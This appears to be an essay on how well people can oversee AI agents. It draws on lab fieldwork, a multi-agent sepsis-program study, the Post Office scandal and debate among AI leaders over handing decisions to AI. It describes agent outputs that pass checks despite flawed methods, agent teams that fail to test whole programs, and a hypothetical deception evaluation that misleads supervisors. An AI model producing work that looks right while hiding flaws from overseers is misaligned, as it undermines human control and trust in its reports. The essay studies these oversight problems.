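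### A fly that stood in for the group

Even an attentive overseer can struggle to work out what an agent has done. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh report on a computational biology laboratory where scientists tested how well agents handle ordinary research tasks. Their fieldwork covers three ways of overseeing an agent.

Checking only an agent's output afterwards can miss errors in its method. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Its answers fell within the permitted range, so they would have passed a check of the output. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" because, when the scientists examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened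 to move at close to the average speed.

Checks like this take time. Passi and Singh also describe a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes half an hour, and many people could look up the answer in less time.

In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, he can see within seconds that something has gone wrong. But he can't tell from the graph if every label is off by one frame of video. This happens when the agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one, and the program still runs despite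 the mistake.

The scientists also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. With brief instructions, it had to work out the method itself and did slightly worse. Detailed instructions took the scientists more effort and, to their surprise, made the agent more expensive to run. They also worried that instructions could contain so much of the solution that the agent had little left to decide. A user who writes instructions that detailed is still making the decisions and doing much of the work.

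This evidence comes from one laboratory, where the scientists were looking for agents' mistakes. A biologist with a deadline would probably have accepted the single fly. The scientists mostly examined finished runs, so the graph shows what a person could watch for, but not how well anyone does this while an agent is working.

### The moral crumple zone

If the biologist published that result and a colleague exposed the error, the biologist would take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

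This resembles Cook and Woods's double bind of responsibility without authority. The insurer's employee has the authority to reject any claim, but she doesn't have time to use it. If the customer with the leaking roof sues, the employee's name is on the refusal, and the manager who gave her 600 claims a day is not named in the file.

The British Post Office scandal is an extreme case of misplaced blame, although it didn't involve AI. Kahn and colleagues describe how faulty accounting software wrongly showed that money was missing, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong.

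Kahn and colleagues also observe that when automated cars crash, people often blame the software rather than the driver, even if the driver misused it. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide before a failure who can halt an agent, and to give that person the time and training to do it. Otherwise a court may have to work out who was really in control.

### A decision that no agent made

Sometimes the agents haven't made the hard decision either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

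It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

while a budget of $1,000 pays for the treatment of only 14 patients, which leaves at least half of the sepsis cases to die. Whoever wrote the program had to choose between lives and money.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

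Agents in a team mostly kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to try to fix the problem if they noticed it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought the teams back to about the single agent's level.

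The study used only Claude models, and the model that classified the agents' behaviour was given each program's results, which may have influenced its classifications. In a second task, a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and the same behaviour explained less of the difference between teams and single agents. The safety lead was also an agent, so we don't know whether a human lead would do as well.

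A hospital manager approving the team's finished program would see that it ran and met its budget. Unless she asked how many sepsis patients it missed, she would also be approving a tradeoff between lives and money that nobody had consciously made.

### Supervising AI that builds AI

The stakes are highest when agents do AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September and speeds up development of the next model. A mistake that a supervisor approves can therefore end up in a model that does even more of the research.

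Suppose an agent is testing whether a new model deceives its users. It tests one kind of conversation and treats the result as typical of all of them, as the laboratory's agent did with the fly. The supervisor sees a low rate of deception and approves the model. This error is much harder to spot than a dangerous command, and an automated check built from a similar model might miss it too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he added that if AI builds its successors with too little supervision, their abilities could grow too fast for people to control or adapt to (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Slower progress would give supervisors more time for each decision, but they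 would still have to use it to examine the research.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

So far, decisions have passed to agents without anyone choosing to give them up. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued about whether people should give them up deliberately. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

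Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

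The case for delegation is that if AI prevents more deaths than people do, keeping people in charge costs lives. Its supporters point to self-driving cars. A human veto can also make good decisions worse. With e, d and f now describing the agent's decisions instead of its requests, the error rate after a person's review is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, and the person corrects half of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct decisions, the error rate rises to 5.9%. Review helps only if the person overturns fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions, and this limit gets stricter as the agent improves.

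That calculation works only if we can tell which decisions were wrong. We usually can after a car crash, but no measure of accuracy determines how much a hospital should spend to save a life. People who will live with such a choice have a claim to take part in it, even if an AI would decide faster or more consistently. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up self-determination or legitimate government, and has said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they decide worse.

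Caution also makes sense for practical reasons, including the loss of practice and the shared failures that earlier sections described. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for driving, but it fails in the sepsis example, where writing the program is a task that also puts a price on patients' lives. A hospital could separate the two by having people decide, with time and advice, how much to spend per life saved, and having the agent apply that figure to every patient. People would then make one very hard decision instead of approving thousands of cases they can't examine.

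Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control of AI. To test whether people are in control, their companies could plant flawed experiments among their agents' results and publish how many the human supervisors catch.
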